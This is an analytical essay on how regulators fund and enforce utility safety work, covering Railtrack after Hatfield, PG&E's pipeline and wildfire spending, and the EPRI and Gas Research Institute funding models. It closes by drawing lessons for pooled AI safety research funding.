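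Railtrack now had to pay for emergency repairs, new track and compensation for delays. Smith (2004), in *Are Britain's railways costing too much?*, found that the whole industry's cash costs rose by 47% between 1999–2000 and 2001–02. Railtrack was already in trouble over its modernisation of the main line from London to Glasgow, which had an initial budget of £2.1 billion and by 2004 was expected to cost about £8 billion. The government brought forward £1.5 billion of funding, but the company's finances kept worsening. On 7 October 2001 the High Court placed it in administration, a form of insolvency, because it was unable or unlikely to pay its debts.

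Shareholders lost a large part of their investment, far more than Railtrack could have saved by not replacing the rail on one curve. Its directors would have had a strong financial reason to replace it if they had understood the danger, which is another sign that ignorance mattered more than a deliberate decision to save money. The courts added little to the loss. A judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against the managers, and fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Railtrack's successor £3.5 million for breaking safety law. The £3.5 million fine was about a seventh of the delay bonuses Railtrack had earned in 1998–99.

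### The cost of catching up

In October 2002 a new company, Network Rail, took over the tracks. It has no shareholders to pay dividends to, so it can't gain by cutting maintenance to raise profit. The National Audit Office's *Regulating Network Rail's efficiency* (2011) reports that its maintenance and renewal spending in 2003–04 was 137% higher than the average for the four years before the crash.

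Part of the increase paid for work that should have happened earlier. Network Rail (2004) defended itself by distinguishing spending from costs, and said it was doing far more work to make up for past underinvestment. But its forecast of annual spending on operations, maintenance and renewals also rose quickly, from about £4 billion in March 2002, when it bid for Railtrack, to more than £6 billion one year later. The regulator eventually allowed £22.2 billion over five years, or about £4.4 billion a year, and expected spending in 2008–09 to still be about 30% higher than before the crash.

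At first, Network Rail was under almost no pressure to economise. The Strategic Rail Authority, the public body that funded the railway, promised to cover whatever the company spent above the regulator's allowance in 2003–04. The regulator put the excess at about £3 billion. In 2004 the National Audit Office objected that funding without conditions gave the company no incentive to seek value for money. The government replied that lenders needed the assurance and that Railtrack's records were too poor to base meaningful conditions on. Those poor records, which had made neglect of the track hard to detect, now made it hard to detect waste as well.

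The regulator later brought back fixed allowances, but they had less effect on Network Rail than they would have on an ordinary company. Palmer and Newbery explain that an ordinary company's investors lose money if it overspends, so they press its managers to save. Network Rail had no shareholders and the government guaranteed its debt, so the government bore the risk instead of investors. The main pressure on managers came from their bonuses and reputations. The National Audit Office also warned in 2004 against adding "patch and mend" repairs to the rate base as if they were renewals. Doing so would have overstated the value of the assets and let the company borrow to pay for routine work.

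The regulator estimated that Network Rail's maintenance and renewal in 2008 was 34% to 40% less efficient than the best in Europe. The gap was the same as in 2003, although the company had made savings of 27% since then. Network Rail questioned whether the figures for different countries were comparable, and the regulator couldn't fully explain the gap.

The track did become much safer. Hazell reports in Rail Engineer that the number of broken rails fell from 952 in 2000 to 68 in 2021–22, and credits changes in how the railway manages its rails. Those changes cost money, but the spending after the crash was probably higher than safety required. Between 2003–04 and 2008–09, while Network Rail made its savings, the published measures of safety and reliability stayed the same or improved. Some of the savings may only have come from postponing work, though, and in 2011 the auditors were still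 asking the regulator to find out how much.

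## Rate-case records: charging customers for gas pipeline and wildfire safety

A commission can let a utility charge customers for safety work without making sure the work happens. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut inspections and repairs for years before one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, and experts later disagreed about whether it had spent all the money it collected. After its power lines started several destructive wildfires, PG&E spent heavily on prevention and planned to bury 10,000 miles of line, on which it would earn a return. The best study of the programme finds that cheap shutoff settings did the most to prevent fires. California has responded by denying shareholders a return on some wildfire spending, but the amounts are probably too small to weaken the incentive to build more.

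### How a safety cost reaches bills

Customers pay for most safety costs based on a forecast. Suppose a commission expects a gas company to spend $40 million a year on inspecting pipes, and sets prices to bring in that amount. The company may then spend a different amount, and until the next rate case its shareholders keep any savings and cover any overspending.

The commission can tie what the company collects more closely to what it spends. With a tracker, the commission adjusts prices between rate cases so that customers pay what the company actually spends. With a one-way balancing account, the company records what it collects and spends and returns any unspent money to customers, but it can't collect more if it overspends.

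| Mechanism | Company spends $30 million | Company spends $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Customers pay $40 million; company keeps $10 million | Customers pay $40 million; company loses $10 million |
| Tracker | Customers pay $30 million | Customers pay $50 million |
| One-way balancing account | Customers pay $30 million | Customers pay $40 million; company loses $10 million |

A balancing account stops the company from profiting by skipping inspections, but doesn't make it do them. If the company has too few inspectors, it returns $10 million to customers and leaves the pipes uninspected.

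If the commission sets prices on a forecast of construction, a utility can gain more by postponing pipe replacement than by doing it, even though new pipes would add to its rate base. In the earlier example of $100 million of buried lines, customers paid $10.5 million in the first year, most of it to repay investors and give them a return. If a company collects the same sum for new pipe but doesn't install it, it raises no money from investors and keeps about $10 million a year until the next rate case.

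### PG&E's pipelines before the explosion

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E transmission pipeline ruptured under a neighbourhood of San Bruno, near San Francisco. The gas ignited and burned for more than an hour and a half. The fire killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E had laid that stretch of pipe in 1956. One weld was so poor that the installers could have seen the defect.

PG&E had committed to replacing 15 miles of old transmission pipe a year, but in 2000 it ended that commitment and began choosing pipes by its own estimates of risk. Its managers expected the change to save $60 million, and PG&E did not carry out the new programme after 2004. The change could have been sensible if it had been carried out, since a company that finds its worst pipes can replace fewer of them. The figures below come from the CPUC's *Presiding Officer's Decision* (2014), in which an administrative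 law judge ruled on PG&E's conduct.

| | Earlier | Before the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission pipe replaced | 15 miles a year promised | 25 miles in total, 2000–2010 |
| Unionised maintenance workers | 302 in 1998 | 220 in 2010 |
| Pipe inspected from the inside | 125 miles a year, 2005–2008 | 26 miles a year, 2009–2010 |
| Reported leaks repaired on the main long-distance pipes | Most or all, 2001–2006 | Half or fewer in 2007, 2009 and 2010 |

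A company can inspect a pipe from the inside by sending through it an instrument that detects dents, thin walls and cracks. PG&E increasingly used a cheaper method, in which engineers dig where they judge corrosion to be most likely. Its gas engineers wrote in 2008 that they would strongly prefer to use the instrument on high-pressure lines, "but that is not financially viable at current funding rates". In 2009 managers set the budget for this kind of work 32% below the gas division's request.

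The Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), the office that represents customers before the commission, told the judge that PG&E had admitted an internal inspection would have revealed the fatal defect. PG&E argued that nothing a reasonable operator would have done after the pipe was in the ground could have prevented the explosion. The defect was older than the budget cuts, but if the admission is right, the company gave up its best chance of finding it.

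PG&E cut capital spending as well as operating spending, which the Averch–Johnson model would not predict. The cuts are more consistent with regulatory lag, which lets a utility keep what it saves between rate cases. PG&E's managers had announced that shareholders would keep any savings.

### Did PG&E spend what it collected?

The commission's safety staff hired Overland Consulting to compare PG&E's spending on gas transmission with what its prices had allowed for. PG&E hired another consultancy, Brattle, which says in *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* that it reached the opposite conclusion from Overland's. The judge's decision gives both sides' totals for 1997 to 2010.

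| | Commission's auditors | PG&E |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs allowed | $1,021 million | $1,058 million |
| Operating costs spent | $981 million | $1,101 million |
| Capital allowed | $1,733 million | $1,355 million |
| Capital spent | $1,616 million | $1,617 million |
| Overall difference | $157 million underspent | $305 million overspent |

The two sides agreed almost exactly on how much capital PG&E had spent, but were $378 million apart on how much the commission had allowed. In every year but one, PG&E's gas transmission prices had come from a settlement that set the total customers would pay, but not how much of it was for pipes or inspections, so each expert had to work backwards from the total. The judge decided that neither method could show whether PG&E had underspent.

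The exception was 2004, when the commission ruled on the costs itself. Both experts largely agreed that PG&E spent about $70 million less that year than the commission had allowed. Even this figure covers both safety and other work, because PG&E's accounts didn't separate them.

The judge found that PG&E had broken the law without needing to settle the dispute. California requires a utility to run a safe system regardless of how much its prices allow it to spend, and PG&E's own expert agreed that the amount included in its prices was a separate question from how much it ought to spend. The company's internal budget papers, which its expert did not contest, persuaded the judge that executives had cut safety spending to raise profits. The judge called the cuts an unsafe practice, but found good evidence of them mainly for 2008 to 2010, not for the whole period since 1998, as the commission's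 staff had alleged.

In a second audit, the same auditors found that PG&E had not spent $50 million it collected in the decade before the explosion to improve the small pipes that deliver gas to homes (Insurance Journal, 2013). PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had since spent more than it received.

A lack of money from customers doesn't explain PG&E's cuts, because the company couldn't point to any safety improvement that the commission had refused to fund. The CPUC (2015) also concluded that PG&E had put off some necessary work even though the commission had let it recover the cost. Nobody has established how much money this involved. The evidence supports a narrower charge than the Division of Ratepayer Advocates' claim that PG&E "pocketed the money" customers had paid for safe pipelines. A regulator that allowed an AI developer money for safety research would need to specify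 the work and require separate accounts at the start, because PG&E's auditors couldn't reconstruct either one afterwards.

The commission had also failed to check the work. An independent panel concluded that the commission lacked the resources to monitor PG&E's pipeline safety programme, according to a press release by the CPUC (2011). Federal accident investigators at the NTSB listed the commission's failure to notice the programme's flaws among the contributing causes of the accident. The commission's audits mainly reviewed documents. PG&E's pipeline safety team spent about two thirds of its time for six months preparing for the audit held in May 2010, four months before the explosion.

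### The 2015 penalty

In April 2015 the commission imposed penalties of $1.6 billion on PG&E, for the explosion and for poor records and misclassified pipelines elsewhere.

| Order | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay for future pipeline safety work | $850 million |
| Refund gas customers | $400 million |
| Pay a fine to the state | $300 million |
| Carry out more than 75 other safety measures | About $50 million |

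The judges had proposed a fine of $950 million, which would have gone to the state's budget, and no payment for future pipeline work. The commission directed much of that money to pipeline work instead. Of the $850 million, $688.5 million was for capital, according to a PG&E filing. The company had to offset that sum against its rate base, so customers got the new equipment without paying for it or for a return on it.

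The commission's president, Michael Picker, doubted that the penalty would hurt PG&E, because its shares had risen 3% since he proposed it a month earlier (KQED, *CPUC Approves $1.6 Billion Fine for PG&E Over San Bruno Disaster*). The rise is weak evidence, because investors may have expected something worse.

The penalty was about ten times the $157 million that the auditors thought PG&E had underspent. Leaving aside compensation for victims, a company that expected the same savings and penalty would gain from underspending if it thought its chance of being caught was below about 10%. PG&E's budget papers came to light only after an explosion.

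### A pipe-replacement tracker in Illinois

A tracker for new pipes would have removed PG&E's gain from postponing them, since a company under a tracker collects nothing until it has done the work. Illinois tried this with a 2013 law that let gas companies add a surcharge to bills between rate cases to pay for replacing old pipes. The surcharge included a return on each new pipe, and the state commission reviewed the costs afterwards. The surcharge could raise a company's basic revenue by no more than an average of 4% a year.

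Peoples Gas, which serves Chicago, used the surcharge for a programme it had begun in 2011 to replace about 2,000 miles of iron pipe by 2030. The work went ahead, but by 2015 the expected cost had risen from about $2.6 billion to about $8 billion. That year, auditors working for the commission criticised the company's planning and cost control. The commission paused the programme in November 2023, and the surcharge law expired at the end of that year. In 2025 the commission told Peoples Gas to concentrate on the riskiest iron pipes and retire them by 2035.

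The tracker can't be the only reason for the higher cost, because much of the poor planning came before it started in 2014. Peoples Gas was also raising the pressure in its network and moving meters outdoors, which made the project larger. But the case does show the weak cost control that NARUC's manual associates with guaranteed recovery, which is the opposite of the danger in PG&E's case.

### Five ways to prevent wildfires

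PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. It then tried several ways to keep its power lines from starting more fires. *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) compares these methods on the 25,000 miles of PG&E's local lines in areas of high fire risk. It counts fires that start when a tree or branch touches a line, which account for nearly all the land burned by fires from these lines.

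| Measure | Cost | Reduction in ignitions | Mostly earns a return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burying lines | $3 million a mile | 100% (assumed) | Yes |
| Insulating overhead wires | Not estimated | Not estimated | Yes |
| Clearing all vegetation within 12 feet | $250,000 a mile | 48% | No |
| Fast-trip settings | $150 million a year | 82% | No |
| Planned power shutoffs | $100 million a year | 100% while the power is off (assumed) | No |

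Fast-trip settings make a line's existing safety equipment more sensitive on dangerous days. If a branch touches the line, the equipment cuts the power almost at once, before the contact can start a fire. In a planned shutoff, the company turns off a line in advance when it forecasts extreme danger.

To estimate the effect of clearing vegetation, Warner and colleagues used weather and other data from 2015 to 2019 to predict each line's daily risk of starting a fire. They then compared lines that PG&E had cleared with lines of nearly equal risk that had only routine trimming. They could make this comparison because PG&E hadn't cleared its riskiest lines first. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 3% to 73%. It is no longer statistically significant when they match each cleared line with one other line instead of two.

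The estimate for fast-trip settings has a narrower range, from 67% to 90%. PG&E had turned the settings on everywhere by 2022, so Warner and colleagues had to compare dangerous days before and after the change. Other improvements over the same years could explain part of the drop, although the predicted risk on those days was about the same in both periods. Warner and colleagues left out insulated wire because PG&E had installed too little to measure its effect, and they couldn't assume that it always works.

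They estimate that ignitions in 2022 and 2023 would have been 4.5 times as common without PG&E's efforts, and they attribute about 80% of the reduction to fast-trip settings. These settings also cost far less per building saved from fire than any other measure. Even combined with planned shutoffs, they cost less than burying lines, the most capital-intensive measure. Clearing vegetation, the main labour-intensive measure, cost the most because plants grow back, while a buried line stays safe for decades.

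Their figures allow a rough estimate of the gap. Fast-trip settings caused about 6 million customer-hours of outages a year, which cost customers around $60 million. With the $150 million programme added, the total is about $8,000 a year for each mile of line. Replacing a mile of overhead line takes about 1.25 miles of underground line, which costs $3.75 million. With a 40-year life and a 7.5% return, customers would pay about $375,000 for it in the first year, less some $16,000 saved on routine trimming.

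Burying looks better on the few lines where a fire would do the most damage, and fast-trip settings leave 18% of the risk in place. But once those settings are on, burying a line prevents less damage, so it costs about four times as much for each building it saves. Warner and colleagues estimate that fast-trip settings and planned shutoffs can match the safety gain from burying PG&E's 8,000 riskiest miles of overhead line, for about $30 billion less. A report from the UC Berkeley Goldman School likewise recommends relying on fast-trip settings and insulated wire instead of burying more lines.

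### Did PG&E prefer the measures that earn a return?

PG&E plans to bury 10,000 miles of power line. At $3 million a mile, that would add $30 billion to its rate base. If shareholders supplied half of the money and earned 10%, they would receive $1.5 billion in the first full year. If they would have accepted 9%, $150 million of that would be surplus. PG&E would earn almost nothing from using fast-trip settings.

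Synapse Energy, a consultant for the consumer group The Utility Reform Network, argues in *PG&E's Undergrounding Program Benefits Shareholders More Than It Reduces Wildfire Risk* that PG&E has also buried the wrong lines. It examined 584 miles that the company chose to bury using one of its risk models. Nearly two thirds were in the safer half of PG&E's lines, and only 75 miles were in the riskiest tenth, which contained 681 miles. Under a newer model, 35% of the buried miles were in the riskiest tenth.

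This is consistent with a company that wanted a bigger rate base and didn't much care where the lines were. But the witness was arguing one side of a rate case, and some risky lines may be hard to bury because of rock or steep ground. PG&E also failed to send its tree crews to the riskiest lines first, even though it earned no return on their work, so poor planning explains at least some of the bad targeting.

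PG&E also adopted fast-trip settings across its high-risk area within about two years, although they offered hardly any profit. It probably did so because it is liable for fires. A company that has just gone bankrupt over wildfires has a strong motive to prevent them by any method that works, and the return on capital then affects how much it builds beyond that. Warner and colleagues warn that both motives can lead a utility to spend more than its customers would want.

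A PG&E spokesperson defended the plan in Canary Media's *California's biggest utility plans to bury 10,000 miles of power lines*, saying that strengthening an overhead line and keeping trees away from it costs about as much per mile as burying it and removes less risk. Warner and colleagues' findings partly support this, since burying lines did better than clearing vegetation. But PG&E's comparison leaves out fast-trip settings, the cheapest alternative.

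PG&E has a stronger case on reliability. Warner and colleagues attribute very roughly 8 million customer-hours of ordinary outages a year to the high-risk areas, so the 6 or 7 million from fast-trip settings may have nearly doubled the time that people there spend without power. About 5% of those hours fell on customers who depend on electric medical equipment. Burying lines avoids most of these outages. It also protects the lines from storms and fires, a benefit that Warner and colleagues value at about $300,000 a mile, a tenth of the cost of burying. Their estimates already include the cost of fast-trip outages, but they had to guess the cost of an hour without power, and somebody who needs a ventilator might reasonably put it far higher.

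None of this would have prevented PG&E's worst fire, the Camp Fire of 2018, which destroyed two thirds of the buildings lost to fires started by the company's equipment between 2015 and 2023. According to Synapse Energy, proper maintenance would have prevented it.

### Denying shareholders a return

California has twice ordered its large electric utilities to build wildfire protection without a profit for shareholders. Under AB 1054, passed in 2019, they can't earn a return on equity on the first $5 billion they collectively invest in reducing fire risk, according to an analysis by the state's Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. SB 254, passed in September 2025, adds another $6 billion. The new exclusion runs through 2035, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Enacts New Electric Transmission Financing Programs* (2025).

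Shareholders lose much less under these laws than they did from the San Bruno penalty. Customers still pay the whole cost of the equipment, but the utility can raise the money by selling bonds, which are repaid through a special charge on customers' bills. Lenders accept a low interest rate because the charge is a very safe source of repayment. In the example with half equity at 10%, shareholders would have earned $300 million on $6 billion in the first year. Under SB 254 they earn nothing on that $6 billion, and customers pay bond interest instead.

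Lake County News' *California Legislature passes SB 254, landmark electricity affordability legislation* gives an estimated saving of $3 billion over ten years. That is ten times the shareholders' entire first-year return, and customers would still pay interest on the bonds, so the estimate looks high. But customers would also avoid the income tax that utilities collect on top of a return on equity.

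The laws probably do little to change which measures utilities choose. Once a utility has used up its share of the excluded amount, it earns the usual return on its next dollar of capital. California's three large utilities spend about $9 billion a year on wildfire prevention, including operating costs, so they could use up $5 billion or $6 billion quickly. Suppose a utility plans $8 billion of capital spending and can earn nothing for shareholders on the first $5 billion. If it drops a $1 billion project, its shareholders lose $50 million a year, the same as without the law. To remove the incentive, the state would have to exclude the last dollars a utility invests instead.

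PG&E's plans after AB 1054 are consistent with this. In 2021, two years after the law passed, the company announced that it would bury 10,000 miles of power lines, and the excluded amount would have covered only a small part of the cost. This doesn't prove that the exclusion had no effect, because nobody knows what PG&E would have planned without the law. It is too early to judge SB 254. Its first draft would have excluded $15 billion. S&P Global quotes analysts at the bank Jefferies who considered the final law good for utilities overall, but their assessment also covers the law's new fund for wildfire claims.

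Another part of SB 254 may affect utilities' choices more. When they plan wildfire work, they must now consider how long each measure takes and how much risk it removes for its cost. They must also estimate the cost per avoided ignition for each risk or explain why they can't, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 254* (2025). A commission could use these figures to challenge a plan to bury lines where fast-trip settings would be enough. But cost per avoided ignition treats all ignitions alike. Only about 0.5% of fires from PG&E's lines grow beyond 10,000 acres, but they account for a large share of the buildings destroyed. A utility could report a low cost per avoided ignition by preventing many small grass fires while leaving its most dangerous lines unchanged.

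## Programme records: safety research funded by utility customers

When one company pays for safety research, others can often use the results for free, so each has a reason to let others pay. From the 1970s, American regulators largely overcame this problem by letting utilities charge customers for contributions to two shared institutes, one for electricity and one for gas. Contributions fell quickly once utilities faced competition. Only part of the money had gone to safety, and much of the gas institute's budget went to finding new uses for gas.

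### Why companies underfund shared research

Suppose a $10 million study of cracked pipes would save each of 100 gas companies $500,000. The study is worth $50 million to the industry, but no company would pay for it alone. If every company contributes $100,000, each comes out $400,000 ahead. But a company that keeps its $100,000 makes the study only 1% smaller and, if the savings shrink in proportion, loses $5,000 in benefits. Economists call this free-riding, and if every company does it, nobody carries out the study.

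A regulated monopoly has less reason to free-ride. If its commission lets it add the $100,000 contribution to its prices, its shareholders save nothing by refusing to pay. A utility in Ohio also loses no customers when a utility in Oregon uses the same research. Utilities could even earn a return on research projects that a commission included in the rate base, according to *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

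A utility that only recovers its contribution gains nothing by paying it, though, so something else has to make it want to join.

### The Electric Power Research Institute

Congress pushed the electricity industry to fund research. In November 1965 a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. The criticism that followed led Senators Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings to propose a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity. EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978) describes the industry's response. Its joint research council was spending $7 million to $10 million a year, while the council's own study called for $30 billion over three decades, including government money.

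Shearon Harris, who led the utilities' trade association, found that few chief executives saw the value of a long-term joint programme. The executives wanted to know how soon their money would produce something customers would appreciate. In 1971 Harris persuaded the national association of state regulators to back the plan, a step towards letting utilities recover their contributions. The next year the senators agreed to wait while the industry organised itself, and Harris promised to support their bill if the industry failed to do so.

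The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) began work in January 1973 with one employee, its president, Chauncey Starr. Five years later it had a staff of nearly 420 and a budget of about $220 million. Although the EPRI Journal is the institute's own magazine, its account of the founding is believable because it attributes the founding largely to the threat of a federal takeover.

EPRI set each member's dues by a formula based on its customers, generating capacity and revenue. In return, members got all the research results and could serve on the committees that advised on projects. At the peak, members had about 90% of the country's generating capacity, according to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*, which draws on interviews with EPRI managers in 1997.

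An institute funded by an industry's dues may hesitate to publish bad news about that industry. Starr said EPRI's board had never asked him to hold back technical results. EPRI also decided early not to testify for either side in licensing disputes, so that outsiders would trust its findings.

### Nuclear safety after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours while the operators believed the valve had closed, and about half the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had warned the operators in Pennsylvania.

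Within months, the utilities set up the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center at EPRI. Its staff reconstructed the accident and searched reports from other reactors for warnings of another. Reactor owners had an unusually strong reason to share this work, because an accident at one company's reactor brings new rules and public opposition for all of them. Withholding a warning from an owner that hadn't paid would have put the paying owners at risk too.

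Federal regulators then required owners to show that their relief and safety valves would work in an accident. The owners of pressurised-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, had EPRI test full-size valves on the whole group's behalf, with high-pressure steam and water. Some safety valves chattered, opening and closing so rapidly that they could damage themselves. The results helped owners choose better valve settings. Free-riding was a smaller problem here because every owner needed test results to satisfy the regulator.

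It is hard to say how much safer the shared research made reactors. The editor of the EPRI Journal (June 1980) wrote that people working on the problem had already improved nuclear safety, but the magazine had prepared that issue with the centre's own staff. *40 Years After Three Mile Island*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, cites an EPRI study in which American plants were nearly 100 times safer than federal goals require. That figure is based on calculated risk, not a count of accidents, and the industry paid for both the study and the publicity.

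### The Gas Research Institute

The gas industry founded its own institute in 1976, during a gas shortage. By March 1979 the Gas Research Institute had 190 members, mostly pipeline companies and local distributors. It paid laboratories and universities to do research and did none itself.

The money came from a surcharge on gas that moved through interstate pipelines. Each year the institute sent its budget and a five-year plan to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates those pipelines. FERC's staff reviewed the plan and the public commented on it. Once FERC approved the budget, the pipelines could add the surcharge to their prices. FERC therefore did not have to examine each company's contribution separately.

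The surcharge rose from 0.12 cents per thousand cubic feet in 1978 to 1.51 cents in 1988, when the institute asked for $175 million and its budget was near its peak. An average household paid about $1.89 a year, too little for most people to notice. But a fertiliser plant that used 20 billion cubic feet a year would have paid about $300,000, and industrial customers fought the surcharge for years.

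State regulators could also block customer funding. After FERC let pipelines charge for the research, Colorado's utility commission refused to let a local company pass the cost on to its customers, and the state's highest court upheld the refusal (Erickson 1982, *Public Service Co. of Colorado v. Public Utilities Commission*). A company in that position has to pay for the research out of its profit, so it has the usual reason to free-ride on research that others fund.

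### The courts and the customers' benefit

Colorado's commission also challenged the surcharge itself in federal court, arguing that FERC had no authority to make gas customers pay for research on topics such as furnaces and solar energy. Van Pelt (1981), in *Public Utilities Commission of the State of Colorado v. FERC*, rejected the argument, reasoning that research that saved scarce gas would help keep customers' prices down.

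By the late 1980s gas was plentiful, and the institute wanted to sell more of it. It proposed spending about $82 million, more than half of its 1988 research budget, on ways of using gas. Nearly $50 million of that was for homes and businesses, to win markets where people mostly used other fuels. Industrial customers objected that they were paying for research that would raise demand and so make their own gas more expensive.

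A federal appeals court agreed that FERC hadn't answered this objection. Silberman (1989) wrote in the court's opinion in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* that research had to benefit the kinds of customers who were paying for it, and compared charging them for research that would harm them to "taxing the Colonies to support the occupying British army".

FERC approved the research again, and the customers went back to court. In the second ruling, *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Wald (1991) divided the projects by who would benefit from them.

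| Purpose of the research | Example | Could FERC charge gas customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Improve equipment they already use | More efficient appliances | Yes |
| Give them new uses for gas | Gas-powered air conditioning | Yes, except for one refrigeration project |
| Attract users of other fuels | Gas-powered vehicles | No |

FERC's estimates supported the industrial customers' objection about prices. It estimated that the research on uses of gas, taken alone, would raise the price of gas by 15 cents per million British thermal units. Spreading the cost of the pipelines over more gas would save 8.3 cents, leaving an increase of 6.7 cents. For an average household, that comes to about $8.60 a year, more than four times the surcharge. A household that bought better appliances could still save more than that.

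FERC had defended the vehicle project partly because it would make the air cleaner. Wald refused to count this benefit, since people would enjoy it as citizens, not as gas customers. The same reasoning could rule out some safety research, because a safer pipeline protects everyone who lives beside it, including people who heat their homes with electricity. If a regulator applied this test to AI, it could charge a developer's customers for research that made its models more reliable, but perhaps not for research that mainly protected everyone else.

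### A safety formula for gas pipelines

The institute also paid for work on pipeline safety. In 2000 Mark Stephens, an engineer at the Canadian company C-FER, worked out for the institute how far from a burning pipeline people would be in serious danger. The rate at which gas escapes from a broken pipe depends on the pressure, p, and on the area of the opening, which grows with the square of the diameter, d. The heat from the fire weakens roughly with the square of the distance. Setting the heat equal to a level that gives people outdoors a good chance of reaching shelter produces

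r = 0.69 × √(p × d²)

where r is the danger radius in feet, p is in pounds per square inch and d is in inches.

American regulators wrote the formula into their safety rules in 2003. A company can use it to draw a circle around each point on a pipeline. If the circle contains 20 or more occupied buildings, or a place such as a hospital, the company has to assess that stretch of pipe regularly and repair the defects it finds. Any pipeline company can use the formula for free, so no single company had much reason to pay to develop it.

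The pipe that exploded in San Bruno in 2010 was 30 inches wide and had a pressure limit of 400 pounds per square inch, so the formula gives a radius of 414 feet. The fire damage reached about 600 feet. The formula leaves out that fire can spread from house to house. Pipeline companies also had an interest in a smaller radius, since it means fewer miles to inspect. Still, the formula would have identified San Bruno as a dangerous place for a pipe to fail. More research wouldn't have fixed PG&E's problem there, which was its reluctance to pay for inspections.

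The institute's budgets don't show how much it spent on safety. In a 2004 plan, its successor allotted $30 million of a proposed $48 million a year to transmission and distribution pipes. That $30 million covered safety along with reliability, environmental work and ways to cut costs. The rest was $7 million for equipment that uses gas, $7 million for gas supply and $4 million for administration.

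### How competition reduced the funding

Utilities began cutting research before most of them had competitors. GAO asked 80 electric companies about their spending in 1996, and research managers said they were cutting costs to prepare for competition. The amounts in the table are in 1995 dollars.

| | Before | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities' spending on electricity research | About $710 million (1993) | $476 million | −33% |
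| Members' contributions to EPRI | $424 million (1994) | $300 million | −29% |
| Large state research programmes | $83 million (1993) | $58 million | −30% |

Twelve of the 80 companies left EPRI between 1994 and 1996. Most of the others stayed but paid less, and many moved money from long-term joint projects to short-term private ones. Federal spending on electricity research also fell in 1996, but that was because Congress was trying to reduce the budget. It had grown from 1993 to 1995, while the utilities were already cutting theirs, which supports the managers' explanation.

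Sharing research had become a disadvantage, since an improvement might help a competitor more than the company that paid for it. EPRI responded by letting each company choose which projects to support and denying the results to companies that hadn't paid for them. By 1997 only about 10% of its members supported most of the programme. Companies were more likely to use research they had chosen, which mattered because engineers in the 1980s had widely applied only about a tenth of EPRI's results in some areas. But few members would choose risky long-term work, so EPRI set aside about 12% of its budget for it.

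EPRI still sells research this way. *PSC DR1 Request 34a Portfolio Pricing*, a price list filed with Kentucky's utility regulator, prices membership of one programme, on advanced power plants and carbon capture, at around $40,000. EPRI's 2024 revenue was $503 million, according to tax data from ProPublica. That is about $245 million in 1995 dollars, less than its members contributed in 1996. Some of the revenue now comes from companies abroad.

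Competition damaged the gas surcharge more directly. Suppose a pipeline normally charged 50 cents plus a 1.5-cent surcharge, but a customer who could switch to oil would pay only 45 cents in total. The pipeline still owed the institute its full share of the budget, so it handed over 1.5 cents and kept 43.5. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research* reports that pipelines complained their stockholders were now paying for research meant to help consumers. Two pipelines resigned from the institute, which feared that others would follow.

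From 1994, a pipeline that gave a discount could subtract the discount from the surcharge first and send the institute only what was left. This kept pipelines from leaving, but made the institute's income less certain and moved more of the cost to customers who had no alternative to gas. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) proposed a surcharge that nobody could avoid, for research with widely shared benefits. William Hogan, a professor who sat on the institute's board, told FERC that voluntary payments would fail because of free-riding.

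The industry and its customers agreed instead to phase out the surcharge by the end of 2004. The surcharge raised $688 million over its last seven years, according to the fertiliser industry's trade association. The yearly amount fell to $70 million in 2001 and $60 million from 2002, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Newly combined GTI coping with US natural gas industry R&D challenges* reports. In April 2000 the institute combined with the older Institute of Gas Technology to form the Gas Technology Institute.

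In 2004 the new institute asked to continue a smaller surcharge for five years, which would have cost an average household about 70 cents a year. *GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004) reports that the U.S. Department of Transportation supported the request because the money would help with pipeline research that Congress had ordered. Gas producers and industrial customers opposed it. The institute argued that the agreement to end the surcharge didn't bind it because it was a new organisation. FERC disagreed and denied the request in its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004).

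### Pooled research on AI safety

AI developers have a shared fund too, but it is much smaller, and nobody has to pay into it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now manages the fund, puts its total at a little over $10 million on its page *AI Safety Fund*. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, received over $5 million. They include monitors to catch AI agents scheming against their users and tests of whether agents could help someone cause large-scale harm. The forum plans to spend the rest on narrow, urgent projects.

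| | Money | Who has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Gas Research Institute | $175 million requested for 1988 | Gas customers, through the surcharge |
| EPRI | $503 million in 2024 | Nobody, but companies must pay to see results |
| AI Safety Fund | Just over $10 million since 2023 | Nobody |

The two utility institutes spent most of their money on things other than safety, and AI developers also do their own safety research, so the table exaggerates the difference in effort. But a developer's own research doesn't give outsiders a way to check its models. Electric utilities told GAO that they spent about 0.3% of their revenue on research of all kinds in 1994. For an AI developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the same share would be $30 million, three times what the fund has raised from all its donors.

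Utilities cut their research contributions when they were only beginning to compete, and AI developers already do. A government could require AI developers to pay for shared safety research through a small charge on their sales or compute. The gas surcharge lost support when pipelines had to compete with fuels that didn't carry it, so a charge on AI would need to cover foreign developers who sell in the same market. The law would also have to let the regulator count benefits to the public, or customers could raise the same objection that succeeded in court for gas users.

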